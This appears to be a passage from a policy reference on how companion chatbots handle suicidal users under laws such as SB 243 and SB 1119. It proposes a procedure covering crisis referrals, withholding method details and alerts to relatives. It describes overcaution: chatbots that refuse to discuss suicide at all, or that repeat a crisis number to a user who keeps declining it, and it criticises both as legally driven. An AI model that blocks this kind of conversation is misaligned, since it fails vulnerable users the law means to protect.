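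Some of the law's other provisions may cause trouble in a crisis. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for only an hour at a time, and the clause that sets the limit makes no exception for a suicidal conversation. A company should make sure that a child who hits the limit during such a conversation can reach a person. The law also bars chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health unless they are regulated medical devices. A cautious lawyer might decide that helping with a safety plan counts as treatment.

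### Whether a duty to refer makes every reply the same

The easiest way for a company to prove it followed SB 243 is to show the same notice every time. If its chatbot asks a question first and the user never writes back, the company may have to explain the missing notice in court. The yearly report adds to this incentive because it counts notices and can't include how many people contacted a crisis line. If repeated referrals count as notices, a chatbot that gives the crisis line's number eleven times to someone who keeps declining it will look more diligent than one that gives it once and asks what is wrong.

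SB 243's wording may also push companies towards refusal. The law doesn't define "suicide content", and it requires companies to report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, that would bar any response to a disclosure, even though the same law requires the chatbot to respond with a referral. Lawmakers probably meant to prohibit only harmful responses.

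Lawyers have already read Washington's law more broadly than its wording seems to require. The law, as quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), requires reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling companion chatbots* tells employers that the law prohibits companion chatbots from discussing suicide at all. A company that followed this advice would have its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with the people the law is supposed to protect.

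But a duty to refer doesn't require any of this. SB 243 doesn't set the notice's wording, and it doesn't require the notice to be the whole reply or the conversation to end. The duty may help explain why nearly every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested, nine months after the law took effect, began with a referral, but it has not made the rest of the conversation uniform.

Clinicians have a different kind of duty. When a patient dies, a court generally asks whether the clinician met the profession's standard of care, which depends on the patient and the circumstances. A psychiatrist who gave a suicidal patient a phone number and then changed the subject would struggle to defend that. Doctors also have the means to carry out the duty that Ateev Mehrotra described, to intervene even if that somewhat restricts the patient's liberty. They can examine the patient, call the next day and arrange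 a hospital bed.

A chatbot cannot do any of these things. If lawmakers gave companies the same duty without the same means, many would probably call the police, and an involuntary hospital stay may harm people in borderline cases. Contact with a clinician does not guarantee safety either. Freedenthal cites a study in which roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional in the previous week.

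Oregon's approach seems better than either extreme, because it requires more than a phone number and leaves the content of the response to clinical judgment. Its weakness is that chatbots have no established best practices, so companies will have to borrow from those developed for human helpers. Freedenthal would go further and have AI companies employ permanent teams of mental health professionals, who are trained to help suicidal people and could take over conversations with users who intend to act soon.

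### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator, company or professional body has adopted it. The law sets a minimum throughout.

1. Separate the factual part of the dispute from the rest, and look for evidence about it.
2. If there is strong evidence that a reply can cause serious harm, rule that reply out, whoever wants it.
3. If the evidence is weak or clinicians are split, let the user's preference settle how the chatbot replies. Until the user has expressed one, give more weight to people who have recently been suicidal than to the general public.
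4. Before overriding a user's wishes by contacting someone, require a grave and imminent danger, good reason to think that the contact will help, and the lack of any gentler option that would work. Publish the policy in advance.

The third step is justified because when nobody knows which reply is safer, a user loses little by getting the one they prefer and is more likely to stay in the conversation. Clinicians could object that the evidence is weak only because nobody has run the trials, so users' preferences will nearly always prevail by default. That objection is fair, but the step covers only the manner of the reply, such as whether a question comes before the crisis line. It doesn't allow a chatbot to drop safety questions altogether because a user dislikes them.

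The procedure also depends on who decides that evidence is "strong", and the company running the chatbot has an interest in the answer. The company should publish its reasoning and let outside clinicians and people who have been suicidal challenge it.

### Requests for method details

The chatbot should withhold details of suicide methods from everyone. No trial has tested what happens when a chatbot provides them, but studies of media reports and of restricted access to means both suggest that it would be dangerous. This limited evidence is enough to justify withholding the details, because the harm would be irreversible and a user loses little by not getting them from a chatbot.

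Some novelists and researchers will object to withholding the information. So will people who believe, as one reader of Freedenthal's article commented, that adults should be free to decide whether to live. Withholding it doesn't settle that moral question, but the chatbot can't tell a lasting decision from one that will pass by morning, and guessing would be dangerous. People who want the whole subject blocked will also object, because the chatbot will still talk about suicide.

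### A declined crisis line

When a user who doesn't intend to act on suicidal thoughts soon declines a crisis line, the evidence gives little guidance on whether the chatbot should suggest it again, and experts disagree. Whiteside's coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience wants chatbots to redirect users consistently to trusted people and crisis lines. Since neither the evidence nor expert opinion settles the question, the user's preference should determine how the chatbot keeps offering the line. The chatbot should accept the "no", ask what keeps the user from contacting the line, and show the number in a banner instead of repeating it in every message.

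Whiteside might find this too passive, and a company's lawyers might want a new notice after each mention of suicide. The banner should stay even though some users will dislike it, because it inconveniences them very little and the law may require it.

If the user intends to act soon, the chatbot should keep offering a way to reach a person, and it can openly say why: "I know you don't want to call. I'm going to keep the number here because you've told me you might act tonight." This overrides the user's preference, but they can still ignore the number.

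### An alert to a relative

Suppose an adult tells the chatbot they may attempt suicide tonight, mentions a sister and adds, "Don't tell her." If they have never named her as a contact, the company should not alert her. Nobody has shown that such alerts prevent suicide attempts, and the chatbot can still offer a live counsellor or help the user write to her. If the user seems about to attempt suicide and refuses all help, the company should consider contacting emergency services under the stricter test.

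Whether alerts without consent would do more good than harm depends on how many people would stop confiding in the chatbot because of them. Suppose a company sends alerts about 1,000 users, 2% of whom would otherwise attempt suicide in the next three months, and an alert prevents a quarter of those attempts. The alerts would then prevent five attempts. Now suppose other users with the same 2% risk hear about the policy and stop confiding in the chatbot, and that talking to it would have prevented one in ten of their attempts. Each person who stops adds 0.002 attempts on average, so the policy does net harm if more than 2,500 people stop.

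If conversations with the chatbot prevent a quarter of attempts, the threshold falls to 1,000 people, and if they prevent none, silence causes no deaths. Researchers haven't measured any of these quantities for chatbot users. Someone who thinks chatbots do little good therefore has more reason to favour alerts than someone who thinks they save many lives.

Laura Reiley wants chatbots to bring in outside help once a user states a clear plan, so she might well object to this result. A doctor used to a duty to intervene might object too. They could be right, and good evidence that alerts prevent attempts without leading many people to stay silent would be a reason to change the rule.

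The answer is different if the user named the sister in advance and agreed to alerts. "Don't tell her" then conflicts with the user's own earlier decision, and a reviewer who sees some intention to act should send the notice unless the user gives a reason to think she is unsafe. The user may feel betrayed, and a privacy advocate might object that consent means little if people can't withdraw it when it matters. The company therefore has to explain at sign-up that it may alert the contact even if the user objects during a crisis, and let users remove a contact whenever they aren't in crisis.

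In an imminent crisis, the company should both offer the crisis line to a child with a linked account and notify the parent, unless notifying the parent would be unsafe. SB 1119 requires only one of the two, but a child who has declined the line may well decline it again, and a parent can stay with them overnight. Some teenagers will object, and some may stop confiding in the chatbot. Parents whose children never linked an account will also object, because the company won't notify them until their child has died or seriously self-harmed, when the law requires it to do so if practicable.
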